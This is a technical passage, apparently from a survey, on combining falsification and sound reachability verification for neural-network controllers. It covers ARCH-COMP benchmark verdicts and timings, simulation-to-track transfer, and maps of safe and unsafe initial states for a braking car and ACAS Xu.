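where c is the climb rate and a is the acceleration that the pilot chooses. The new climb rate is c + a. A simulator computes exactly these formulas, so there is no differential equation to approximate. Only rounding error remains, and it normally amounts to a minute fraction of a foot. A simulated failure by a foot or more is then as good as a proof, unless two advisories have nearly equal scores and rounding changes which one the network selects. When CROWN-Reach proves a case safe, it bounds the scores at every step and checks that only one advisory can win.

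The competition also defines a discrete-time version of each continuous benchmark, using forward Euler. The same calculation can therefore be wrong for the continuous model but correct by definition for the discrete one. If an engineer defined the braking car by forward Euler with steps of 0.1 seconds, the crash from (40.5, 20) would be a genuine counterexample.

### A verdict belongs to a model

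The competition's single pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds until 1 second. The pendulum meets this requirement under sample-and-hold control but violates it when the controller reacts continuously.

A controller that works with slightly old readings can do better than one that reacts continuously, as a simpler loop shows. Suppose x starts at 1.175 and must fall to 1 within half a second, and the controller sets its rate of change to −0.321x. With continuous feedback, the push weakens as x falls, and x ends at 1.0008, just too high. If the controller updates every 0.05 seconds, each command keeps its initial strength for the whole period, and x ends at 0.9995, just low enough. Something similar may happen in the pendulum. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the two kinds of feedback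 but do not analyse it further.

In VerticalCAS, the verdict depends on the model of the pilot. The two aircraft must be more than 100 feet apart in altitude at each of ten one-second steps, whatever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The pilot has up to three choices at each step, which can give as many as 59,049 sequences. The competition therefore lets tools assume a pilot who always takes the middle acceleration, or one who always takes the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. At an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the system safe with the middle pilot and found a violation with the worst-case pilot.

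A hand calculation suggests that the margin is small. Suppose that the other aircraft starts 129 feet below and that the network's instruction from the first second on is to stop descending. This assumption reproduces all the verdicts the two tools reached. The middle pilot accelerates upwards at 9.4 feet per second squared, and the separation falls to 102.8 feet before it grows again. The worst pilot accelerates at 8.05, and after three seconds the separation is 97.7 feet.

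The benchmark's requirement covers every permitted choice, so the system fails it at this climb rate. The proof for the middle pilot is correct, but it covers only that pilot's choices. A proof for the worst pilot would not quite cover every choice either, because the network's advisories depend on what the pilot does. A choice that keeps the aircraft further apart now may lead to a worse advisory a second later.

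A pipeline that combines a falsifier and a verifier must use the same model for both, including the timing of the controller and the permitted behaviour of pilots, drivers and disturbances. Otherwise, the two can give contradictory results. Suppose the falsifier simulates the braking car by forward Euler with steps of half a second. From (44.5, 20), it computes a stopping distance of 45 metres and reports a crash. The sound verifier computes 0.11 × 20² = 44 metres and returns "safe" for the same state. Each answer is correct for its own model, but a map that combined them would mark the state as both safe and unsafe.

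The one safe exception is that the falsifier may search only some of the behaviour that the verifier's model permits, for example by holding a driver's input constant within each segment. A failure under restricted inputs is still a failure when all inputs are allowed. The verifier cannot safely restrict inputs in this way, because its proof would not cover the others. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, a small error disturbs the vehicle's acceleration. JuliaReach modelled this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

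### From the model to a test track

Even a validated run on a shared model does not show whether the real system fails. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with a self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from 2019. They scanned part of the site and built a detailed copy of it in a driving simulator.

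In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. VerifAI, the scene-based falsifier, varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The centres of the car and the pedestrian always had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% violated this requirement. Fremont and colleagues chose seven cases for the track: two that failed in simulation, three that passed but lay close to failures, and two that passed with only safe cases around them. They ran each case two to five times, for a total of 23 runs.

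| Result in simulation | Violations on the track | Safe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 5 | 3 |
| Passed | 1 | 14 |

Of the runs based on simulated failures, 62.5% failed on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on simulated passes, 93.3% were safe. This is good evidence that falsification can find tests worth running on a real car, which matters because setting up the track tests took about eight people half a day. The percentages are rough. Even if all 23 runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 25% to 92% for the failures and from 68% to almost 100% for the passes. Several runs repeated the same case, so the real uncertainty is greater.

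The test case that passed in simulation but failed on the track is a reason not to trust a high robustness value. In simulation, the car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, more than in one of the two cases that Fremont and colleagues classed as robustly safe. In one of the three track runs of that test case, the distance fell to 1.94 metres.

Some of the gap came from the equipment. The platform that pulled the dummy could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person started it by hand when a timer ran out. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took the timings that had occurred in four track runs and simulated each run five more times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest deviation between two runs in space or time. Two runs that differ by one metre at a single point, or by a constant shift of one second, have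 a distance of 1. For each track run, the average distance to its simulations was between 5 and 11. A proof about the simulator would carry over to the track if its safety margin exceeded a guaranteed bound on this distance, but the safest of the seven simulated cases had a margin of only 3.45 metres.

The five simulations of each run also differed from one another, by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, although the simulator is deterministic. The variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. With such software, even checking the claim about the simulator's output requires repeated simulations, because the same inputs may not reproduce the failure.

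### Later evidence

Later work also finds that simulated failures only partly carry over to physical tests. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving. They cite two studies with small-scale cars, from 2023 and 2025, as evidence of partial transfer. Only eight of the 235 reported how often tests passed or failed, or how often the driving system disengaged. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail, as the table above does for the 2020 experiment.

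They distinguish two kinds of disagreement between simulation and reality. In a false alarm, a test fails in simulation but passes in reality, and engineers may spend time repairing a fault that does not exist. In false confidence, the test passes in simulation but fails in reality. A sound verifier does not protect against this, because it may correctly prove that the same inaccurate model is safe. Small inaccuracies matter most near the boundary between passing and failing. If the real car's brakes responded 0.1 seconds late, a car at 20 metres per second would travel 2 metres further before stopping, and it would crash from every starting state at that speed with a computed gap of less than 2 metres.

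Repeating a failing test in other simulators can filter out false alarms. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use three simulators and treat a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all of them. This removes faults peculiar to one simulator, but simulators can share a mistake, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not show that they match reality. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) addresses the opposite error, in which the model misses real failures. It combines simulation tests with a small amount of data from the real system to predict those failures.

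The accuracy a simulator needs depends on its use. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

Matching verdicts from simulated and real tests do not prove that the simulator is accurate. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) tested a learned controller that performs J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. Two real runs turned the car by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, both within the 10-degree tolerance, and the accepted simulated runs averaged 181.6 degrees. But the simulated car turned at up to 208 degrees per second, compared with 40 for the real one, and the simulated forces reached about ten times the friction limit of a tyre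 on asphalt.

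## Passing what search could not break to a sound verifier

A falsifier that uses up its simulations without finding a failure has checked only the states it sampled. To settle the states between them, the pipeline hands the initial set to a sound verifier. The handover takes four steps:

1. Simulate runs from the initial set, either at random or with a guided search.
2. If a run fails, enclose it in guaranteed error bounds. If the violation is certain, return "unsafe" with that run and stop.
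3. Otherwise, compute an over-approximation of the reachable set from the whole initial set. If it has no point in common with the unsafe set, return "safe".
4. If the two sets overlap, split the initial set into smaller boxes and repeat step 3 for each of them. When the time runs out, return "unknown".

CORA follows this order on most of the benchmarks in the verification competition. CROWN-Reach has the same parts, namely a sampling-based falsifier, a closed-loop verifier, and a routine that splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel, but Sasaki and colleagues do not state the order in which it uses them.

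In step 3 the verifier has to cover the whole initial set, including the states that the search has already tried.

The braking car can produce all three answers. The search over the full rectangle finds a crash at (39, 20), and the pipeline returns "unsafe". If an engineer then forbids starting distances below 45 metres, no run fails, and the verifier checks the worst corner, (45, 20). It computes a gap of 45 − 44 = 1 metre and returns "safe" for the whole set.

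If the engineer allows distances from 42 metres, every run is still safe, but the verifier computes 42 − 44 = −2 for the worst corner and has to split the set. It can then prove all starts with speeds up to 19 metres per second, and all faster starts from at least 44 metres. The remaining box, with distances from 42 to 44 metres and speeds from 19 to 20 metres per second, is less than 1% of the set. The verifier can never prove the worst corner of that box, because it always overestimates the stopping distance by 10%. In most real verifiers the error shrinks as the boxes get smaller, so further splitting often helps.

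### How CORA encloses the loop

CORA stores a set of states as a formula whose variables, called factors, each range from −1 to 1. In a polynomial zonotope, the kind of set that Kochdumper and colleagues use, the formula can contain powers and products of the factors. For the full rectangle of the braking car, the distance is 40 + 20a and the speed is 12.5 + 7.5b, where a and b are the factors. Putting these into d − v²/10 gives the final gap:

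24.375 + 20a − 18.75b − 5.625b².

This formula describes the gap exactly and shows which gap belongs to which start. The square also allows the set to have curved edges. An ordinary zonotope allows only sums of factors, so its edges are straight and it can't closely fit a curved reachable set.

Finding the exact range of such a formula would take too long in a large network, so CORA bounds each term separately. Here b² lies between 0 and 1, and the other two factors lie between −1 and 1. This bounds the gap between −20 and 63.1 metres, while the true range is −20 to 57.5.

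A neural network is harder to enclose because its activation functions are not polynomials. CORA goes through it layer by layer and treats each neuron as follows:

1. Apply the weights to the incoming set. This step is exact.
2. Bound the range of the neuron's input.
3. Fit a quadratic to the activation function over that range.
4. Bound the largest difference between the quadratic and the true function, and add it to the output as an error term.

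A ReLU neuron returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input lies between −1 and 1, one suitable quadratic approximation is 0.25(x + 1)². It is never below the true function and at most 0.25 above it, so the output is uncertain by 0.25. The best-known straight-line approximation, 0.5x + 0.25, can be off by 0.25 in either direction, which doubles the uncertainty. If the input range doesn't cross zero, the ReLU is a straight line over that range and CORA adds no error. Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes therefore often reduces both the error at each neuron and the number of neurons whose input range crosses zero.

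The network's commands are formulas in the same factors as the states. In the earlier example of a loop with u = −x/2, the state is x = a and the command is −a/2, so the next state is a/2 and the range correctly halves. CORA then treats the command as an extra state variable that stays constant for the control period, and encloses the plant's motion using a polynomial approximation and a bound on its error.

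The formulas grow with every layer, so the tool has to shorten them, which adds error. For the six-layer ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratics only in the first two layers and straight lines after that.

### How CROWN-Reach encloses it

CROWN-Reach bounds the whole network with two linear functions of its input, which are guaranteed to lie below and above the command. For the plant, it uses Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. It then combines the linear bounds with the Taylor models, which again preserves how each command depends on the state that produced it.

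*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) presents a different tool built from the same components and explains the drawbacks of propagating a Taylor model directly through the network. A linear Taylor model approximates each neuron without regard to the layers that follow, so errors accumulate. Higher-order models require too much computation. CROWN works backwards from the output, so it can account for later layers when it bounds earlier ones.

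In that tool, the lower and upper bounds must have the same slope. For the ReLU neuron above, 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5 are such a pair. The output is then 0.5x plus a value between 0 and 0.5. This is again a Taylor model, so the plant analysis can continue from it.

For a discrete-time plant, the network analyser can handle the whole loop at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how auto_LiRPA, the library CROWN-Reach is built on, treats the controller and plant as one function and bounds the next state directly. Repeating this gives an enclosure of the state at every step.

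### Verdicts and times in 2026

Some of the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition have several instances, which differ in, for example, the controller or the initial climb rate. The table gives verdict counts for the three tools that model the controller as sample-and-hold.

| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |

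No two of these tools gave opposite verdicts on the same instance. The fourth tool, immrax, reported results on six instances, all with a controller that reacts continuously, so its verdicts apply to different models from the other tools'. The competition report's table and text are inconsistent about one of these six instances, the attitude control of a rigid body.

One of CORA's 14 proofs, for the cart and pole, covers only the shrunken initial set, which has 2.6% of the original volume.

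Proofs took most of the computing time. CORA's seven falsifications took about 13 seconds in total, and its 14 proofs took almost 12 minutes. CROWN-Reach took about 8 seconds in total for its falsifications and about 62 minutes for its proofs. The next table gives times in seconds for some of the instances.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 |
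| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | verified, 825 |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown, 9.5 |
| Cruise control | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 |
| Navigation, standard training | verified, 412 | verified, 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22 | verified, 7.6 |
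| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | no result | unknown, 7.5 |

The airplane and the quadrotor, a small drone, are fair to compare because both models have twelve state variables, six of which vary at the start. The airplane must keep its sideways position within 1 unit of zero, and its three orientation angles between −1 and 1 radian, for 2 seconds. Its initial set includes angles of exactly 1 radian, the upper limit. When JuliaReach started from the highest initial value of every variable, the airplane drifted too far sideways within 0.7 seconds. All three tools falsified the airplane benchmark in 2 to 7 seconds. CROWN-Reach took more than 500 times as long to prove the quadrotor safe as to falsify the airplane. CORA took only about five times as long, which suggests that much of CROWN-Reach's extra time comes from its method and not from the drone.

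Some proofs are as quick as a falsification. Every tool verified the cruise controller in less than 4 seconds. Proof time also depends on how a controller was trained. The two navigation controllers steer the same robot around the same obstacle, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, which required repeated splitting.

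These figures are weak evidence of how long it takes to find a rare failure. Five of the seven instances that CORA and CROWN-Reach falsified are versions of VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system, and CROWN-Reach found those failures by random simulation. The airplane and the double pendulum fail from a corner of the initial set, which is one of the first places an engineer would look. The times also exclude the work CORA's developers did to tune its settings for every benchmark.

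Year-to-year progress has mostly been in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2025) describes the previous round, which used the same 12 benchmarks and had a fifth tool, NNV. The verdicts hardly changed for the tools that returned in 2026. JuliaReach cut its longest proof, for the double pendulum, from 40 minutes to 14 after its developers rewrote parts of the software.

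### A failure at the corner and a proof that needed a second tool

The double pendulum has two links, each with a motor, and starts with both angles and both angular velocities between 1 and 1.3. The names of its two controllers are misleading, because the "more robust" one fails its requirement and the "less robust" one meets a different requirement that leaves more room. The less robust controller must keep all four values between −1.7 and 2 for a full second. A run that starts with all four values at 1.3 is 0.7 below that upper limit, but only 0.2 below the more robust controller's limit of 1.5.

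For the more robust controller, the pipeline ends at step 2 because a run from the top corner violates the requirement. Sasaki and colleagues mention only a simulation of that run for CROWN-Reach, whereas CORA and JuliaReach validated their runs.

The less robust controller goes on to step 3. There, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both split the initial set into smaller boxes and completed the proof, while CORA returned "unknown" after a few seconds. CORA can also split initial sets, as it did for the navigation robot, so it might have completed the proof with more time or other settings.

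An engineer who gets "unknown" from one sound verifier can therefore try another before changing the controller. A proof from any one of them is enough if they all use the same model. Together, the three sample-and-hold tools settled every instance in the competition except the cart-pole and the spacecraft.

### Safe-looking runs without a proof

In the docking benchmark, a small spacecraft approaches another and must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds. The limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance, so the craft has to slow down as it gets closer. Simulated runs look safe, but no tool has proved safety for the full set of initial states.

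Part of the difficulty comes from the initial set. The craft can start 70 metres away in each of two directions, which puts it 99 metres from the target, with a speed of 0.28 metres per second in each direction, or 0.396 overall. The limit at that distance is 0.403. Some runs therefore begin less than 2% below the limit, which leaves a verifier almost no room for error. A craft that coasted straight towards the target at that speed would exceed the limit after roughly ten seconds.

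JuliaReach did prove the requirement after its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which left a quarter of the original volume. The highest starting speed is then 0.198 metres per second, about half the limit. JuliaReach's partial proof for the quadrotor covers only a trillionth of the original volume, because it shrinks each of the six starting ranges to 1% of its width.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to the speed limit, the only nonlinear requirement in the competition. The limit can't fully explain CORA's difficulty, because CORA's enclosure of the craft's position grows out of control before it is compared with the limit. The fastest starts from the nearest corner are an obvious place to search for a failing run, because they have the least room.

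### Searching after a failed proof

The two methods can also run in the opposite order, searching only where the proof has failed. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues (2019) did this in *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* for systems that switch between modes, each with linear dynamics. They did not test neural-network controllers.

Their tool first computes an over-approximation and looks for a sequence of modes along which the computed set touches the unsafe set. Such a sequence may contain a real failure, or the overlap may come from the approximation. To find out, the tool tries to build a run from separate pieces, one per mode. For a car that coasts and then brakes, the pieces are a stretch of coasting and a stretch of braking. An optimiser adjusts where each piece starts and how long it lasts until the coasting piece ends where the braking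 piece starts and the braking piece ends in the unsafe set.

The failed proof makes this search smaller because the computed set limits where each piece can start and how long the system can stay in each mode. Bogomolov and colleagues tested the effect on 19 instances, including a platoon of vehicles and an object that moves across a grid. The optimiser found a counterexample for all 19 with these limits, but for only 7 without them.

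The version without limits found its first counterexample sooner on four of the seven instances that both versions solved. Both versions began with reachability analysis, and Bogomolov and colleagues did not compare them with an ordinary falsifier such as S-TaLiRo. The experiment therefore supports reusing the computed set in the search, but it doesn't show that proving first is faster overall.

Following up every overlap can take a long time. In one grid instance, the analysis produced 275 suspicious sequences, and the optimiser could turn only one into a run. When set to stop at the first success, the tool needed 231 attempts and more than ten hours, almost nine of them in the optimiser.

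The counterexamples are also not fully validated runs. The optimiser accepts a run once the remaining mismatch is below one millionth, and a later check tests only selected points along the run, with a tolerance of 0.001.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies the same order to ordinary control software. A program with k branches can take k^H paths over H control steps, far too many to simulate one by one. RampoNN groups the paths and computes guaranteed bounds on each group's robustness value. If the lower bound is positive, the whole group is safe and the tool discards it. It ranks the remaining groups by how likely they are to violate the requirement and passes them to a falsifier. On a water tank and a car engine, this sped up the search for failures by up to 98.27%.

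### Which order saves work

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a search takes s seconds and finds a counterexample with probability q, while an attempt at a proof takes p seconds and succeeds with probability r. If the second method runs only when the first has settled nothing, the expected times are

- search first: s + (1 − q)p
- proof first: p + (1 − r)s

It is faster to start with the method that has the better chance of an answer per second, so search should go first when q/s is greater than r/p.

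For example, suppose a search takes 5 seconds and succeeds 10% of the time, and a proof takes 60 seconds and succeeds half the time. Searching first takes 59 seconds on average and proving first takes 62.5. If the proof took only 3 seconds and succeeded 90% of the time, proving first would take 3.5 seconds and searching first 7.7. Searching first therefore tends to be faster for a new controller with many faults or a plant that is slow to verify, while proving first tends to be faster for a mature controller on a simple plant.

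The calculation leaves out how the results of one method can help the other. This matters most when failures are rare. If 0.5% of an initial set leads to a crash, random sampling needs 200 runs on average to find one. If a verifier first clears 95% of the set, the states that lead to a crash make up 10% of what is left, and sampling needs only ten runs on average. But the verifier has to split the set to do this, because a single proof attempt on the whole set clears either everything or nothing.

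### What a failed search is still good for

Although safe runs contribute nothing to the proof itself, they can make the verifier's work cheaper.

Simulations can guide the splitting, for instance. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) uses them to decide how to bisect the controller's input set. Simulated commands lie inside the network's true output range, so any sound enclosure must contain them. If simulations produce commands from −2 to 2 and the computed range for one piece is −1 to 1, splitting that piece cannot narrow the overall range. The verifier can therefore split only the pieces whose computed range extends beyond the simulated one.

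A simulated run can also be the centre of an enclosure. One of immrax's methods linearises the system around a central run and computes how far the other runs can stray from it.

The lowest robustness value from the search also limits how much error the verifier's bounds can have and still allow a proof. For the braking car with distances from 42 metres, a good search ends at (42, 20) with a value of 2. The verifier overestimates the stopping distance there by 4 metres, so an engineer who knows both numbers can tell before the first split that the verifier cannot prove that corner safe with this bound. A proof would need a bound on the stopping distance with an error of at most 2 metres.

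## Building a map of safe, unsafe and unknown initial states

The pipeline returns "unsafe" for the braking car's full rectangle, although most of those starting states lead to a safe stop. An engineer usually needs to know which states are safe, to forbid the others or assign them to a different controller. To identify the safe states, the pipeline can divide the initial set into cells and return a separate verdict for each. According to *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021), the simplest division is a uniform grid. A verifier over-approximates the set of states reachable from each cell, and the union of these over-approximations contains every state the system can reach from the whole initial set.

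### The braking car on a grid

Four distance bands of 10 metres and three speed bands of 5 metres per second divide the rectangle into 12 cells. The cell [20, 30] × [15, 20], for example, contains the starts between 20 and 30 metres from the wall with speeds of 15 to 20 metres per second.

The pipeline searches each cell first. The most dangerous start in any cell is the corner with the shortest distance and the highest speed, and a search that follows the slope ends there. It finds a crash in three cells:

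- in [20, 30] × [10, 15], the run from (20, 15) ends with a gap of −2.5 metres;
- in [20, 30] × [15, 20], the run from (20, 20) ends with −20;
- in [30, 40] × [15, 20], the run from (30, 20) ends with −10.

The other nine cells go to the verifier, which checks the same corner with its cautious stopping distance of 0.11v². At the top of the three speed bands, that distance is 11, 24.75 and 44 metres. Eight cells pass. The ninth, [40, 50] × [15, 20], fails because 40 − 44 = −4. Every start in this cell is actually safe, since the car needs exactly 40 metres to stop from its worst corner. The cell stays unknown because the search finds no crash there and the verifier can't prove it safe.

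| Speed (m/s) | 20–30 m | 30–40 m | 40–50 m | 50–60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | falsified | falsified | unknown | proved |
| 10–15 | falsified | proved | proved | proved |
| 5–10 | proved | proved | proved | proved |

Coverage, the share of the initial set that lies in proved cells, is 8/12, or 66.7%.

Cutting the unknown cell in half in both directions gives four smaller cells. The verifier computes these gaps for their worst corners:

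| Smaller cell | Worst corner | Computed gap (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| [40, 45] × [15, 17.5] | (40, 17.5) | 6.3 | proved |
| [45, 50] × [15, 17.5] | (45, 17.5) | 11.3 | proved |
| [45, 50] × [17.5, 20] | (45, 20) | 1 | proved |
| [40, 45] × [17.5, 20] | (40, 20) | −4 | unknown |

Only a quarter of the cell, or 1/48 of the initial set, is still unknown, and coverage rises to 72.9%. More cuts would shrink the unknown part further, but never below about 0.3% of the initial set, because the verifier overestimates by a fixed amount.

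Falsified cells are also worth splitting, because a crash from one corner doesn't make the rest of the cell unsafe. Splitting each of the three falsified cells into four lets the verifier prove three quarters of [20, 30] × [10, 15] and one quarter of [30, 40] × [15, 20] safe, which brings coverage to 81.3%. Coverage can't exceed 87.8% with this verifier, because about 9% of the starts lead to a crash and another 3% are safe by too small a margin for it to prove.

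The quality of the search also affects whether a region is labeled falsified or unknown, but proved labels don't depend on it. In the quarter [30, 35] × [15, 17.5], fewer than one in 200 starts lead to a crash, and those starts are all next to the corner (30, 17.5). A search that follows the slope finds them, but a hundred random runs would miss them all about 64% of the time, and the pipeline would then label the quarter unknown instead of falsified.

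### Falsified cells and wholly unsafe cells

A single failing run makes a cell falsified, so the label doesn't show how much of the cell is dangerous. In the braking map, 2% of the starts in [20, 30] × [10, 15] lead to a crash, compared with 26% in [30, 40] × [15, 20] and 82% in [20, 30] × [15, 20]. Even in the worst of these cells, a car that starts at (30, 15) stops 7.5 metres before the wall.

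A cell is wholly unsafe only if every run from it fails. Simulated crashes cannot prove this, however many there are, just as safe runs cannot prove safety. The proof needs a bound that covers every run. To prove safety, the verifier uses an upper bound on the stopping distance and checks that even the worst start leaves a gap. Proving that every run crashes requires a lower bound instead, and the verifier must check that even the best start leaves no gap.

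The example's verifier has no such underestimate, so a negative gap from it is no evidence of a crash. Suppose the tool also has a lower bound of 0.09v² on the stopping distance. The best start in the part [20, 25] × [17.5, 20] is (25, 17.5), with the longest distance and the lowest speed. The car needs at least 27.6 metres to stop from there and has only 25, so every run from this part crashes.

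The neighbouring part, [25, 30] × [17.5, 20], is also wholly unsafe, but the tool can't prove it. Even the best start, (30, 17.5), is 0.6 metres too close to the wall to stop safely. The tool underestimates the stopping distance from there as 27.6 metres, so it can't rule out a safe stop. The part keeps the label "falsified" until someone splits it further or finds a tighter bound.

For a general closed loop, a tool can apply the test for a validated run to a whole cell. If the entire enclosure lies inside the unsafe set at some moment, every run from the cell fails. The test can miss cells in which every run fails, but at different moments. In the ACAS Xu study, two aircraft that meet head-on cross the 1,000-foot collision circle in about 0.8 seconds. If the first and last runs from a cell to reach the circle do so more than 0.8 seconds apart, the runs are never all inside it at once.

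Disturbances complicate the definition. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, distinguish states that must reach a given set, whatever the disturbance, from states that may reach it under some disturbance. Suppose the car's brakes deliver anything from 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². From (42, 20), the car needs 44.4 metres to stop with the weakest brakes and 36.4 with the strongest, so it may crash, depending on the brakes. From (25, 17.5), it needs at least 27.8 metres, so it must crash.

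To prove a system safe, a tool over-approximates the states that may reach the unsafe set and checks that none of them is a permitted initial state. To find wholly unsafe cells, it would instead compute an under-approximation, a set containing only states that must reach the unsafe set. The FABRIC paper gives three algorithms for computing such under-approximations, but uses them to prove that a system reaches its goal.

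Many published maps have only two labels, and the second can be misleading. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, study a robot that steers by LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser beams. They divide the robot's states into regions and mark as unsafe every region that touches an obstacle. They then mark any region from which the robot might enter a marked one, and repeat this until nothing changes. The unmarked regions are safe for all time. The marked regions include every unsafe start but possibly many safe ones too, and Sun and colleagues say their method doesn't necessarily find the largest safe set. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses a more careful label, "inconclusive", for cells from which an unsafe state may be reachable.

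### A map for the neural ACAS Xu

Clavière and colleagues built a large map with two labels in their study of the collision avoidance networks. They divided the circle on which every encounter begins, which has a radius of 8,000 feet, into 629 arcs of 80 feet. For each arc, they divided the other aircraft's possible headings into 316 intervals of 0.01 radians, giving 198,764 cells in total.

They had to divide the initial set because their verifier works with boxes. A single box around the whole circle would also contain its centre, where the two aircraft have already collided, so a proof would fail before the first step. Separate cells also let many processors work in parallel.

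If the verifier could not prove a cell, it halved the cell in three directions, the two position coordinates and the heading, and tried again on the eight pieces. It could do this twice, so one original cell could end up as 64 boxes. The 12 days of computing ran on a machine with 24 processor cores. Clavière and colleagues calculated the resulting coverage of 90.3% as

c = (100 / K₀) × (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64),

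where K₀ is the number of original cells, n₀ is the number of those proved whole, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pieces proved after one and two rounds of splitting. A piece counts for an eighth of a cell after one round and for a sixty-fourth after two. On the braking map, where each split makes four pieces, the same formula gives (100/12) × (8 + 3/4) = 72.9%.

The ACAS Xu figure is only an approximate share of the starting states. Each arc is a thin curve inside a rectangular box, and when the verifier splits the box, some pieces contain almost none of the arc. The formula still gives those pieces the same weight as the others.

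Clavière and colleagues plot the proved states in green and the rest in red. The red part is equivalent to about 19,300 of the original cells and is unevenly spread. Coverage is around 75% when the other aircraft approaches from the front left or front right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. The front-left and front-right cases also took the most computing, about 50,000 seconds for each 500 feet of the circle, compared with 1,000 seconds or less elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest that these encounters, rather than head-on ones, are the most critical, and that the red states could supply data for retraining the networks.

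That reading may be right, but the map doesn't establish it, because a red state can have a cause other than a real collision or a loose enclosure. The algorithm returns "safe" only if it can also show that the other aircraft leaves the 8,000-foot circle within the 20-second horizon, so a slow encounter could stay red even though the aircraft never come close.

Clavière and colleagues propose adding a falsifier as a next step, which could help separate these cases. Each confirmed collision would mark a red cell as falsified, and those without one would stay unknown. Clavière and colleagues report no collisions, although *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) later found the neural system unsafe.

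The green cells also apply only when the aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, and the other aircraft holds its course throughout. The map does not cover encounters with an aircraft that turns or flies at a different speed.

### How the number of cells grows

A grid with ten bands per variable has 100 cells for two variables, 10,000 for four and a million for six. Letting the two speeds vary in the ACAS Xu study, with ten bands for each, would multiply the number of cells by 100. At the same time per cell, the computation would take more than three years instead of 12 days.

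In practice, engineers split the initial set only as much as a proof requires. The next table shows how two tools divided the initial sets in the verification competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe. In all five cases, the tool proved every box.

| Benchmark | Variables that vary at the start | Tool | Split | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | JuliaReach | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 |
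| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 |
| Navigation, standard training | 2 | CROWN-Reach | 40 × 16 | 640 |
| Navigation, robust training | 2 | CROWN-Reach | 5 × 5 | 25 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | CROWN-Reach | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 |

The number of boxes depends on the controller and the tool as well as the number of variables. The navigation robot's starting position has just two coordinates, yet CROWN-Reach used nearly nine times as many boxes for the standard controller as JuliaReach used for the double pendulum. For the robustly trained controller, which does the same task, 25 boxes were enough. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used three times as many boxes as JuliaReach but finished sooner.

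Splitting some variables more finely than others can save a lot of proof time. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach cut each of the three position coordinates into eight intervals and the forward speed into two, and left the sideways and vertical speeds whole. The proof took 58 minutes. Cutting all six variables into eight would have produced 262,144 boxes, and at the same time per box, the proof would have taken about ten days.

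Clavière and colleagues similarly propose reducing the number of checks in their own method by finding the variable that most influences the system and splitting only along that one. If the braking car's initial set had a third variable with no effect on braking, such as cabin temperature, splitting every cell into eight instead of four would double the number of checks without proving anything more.

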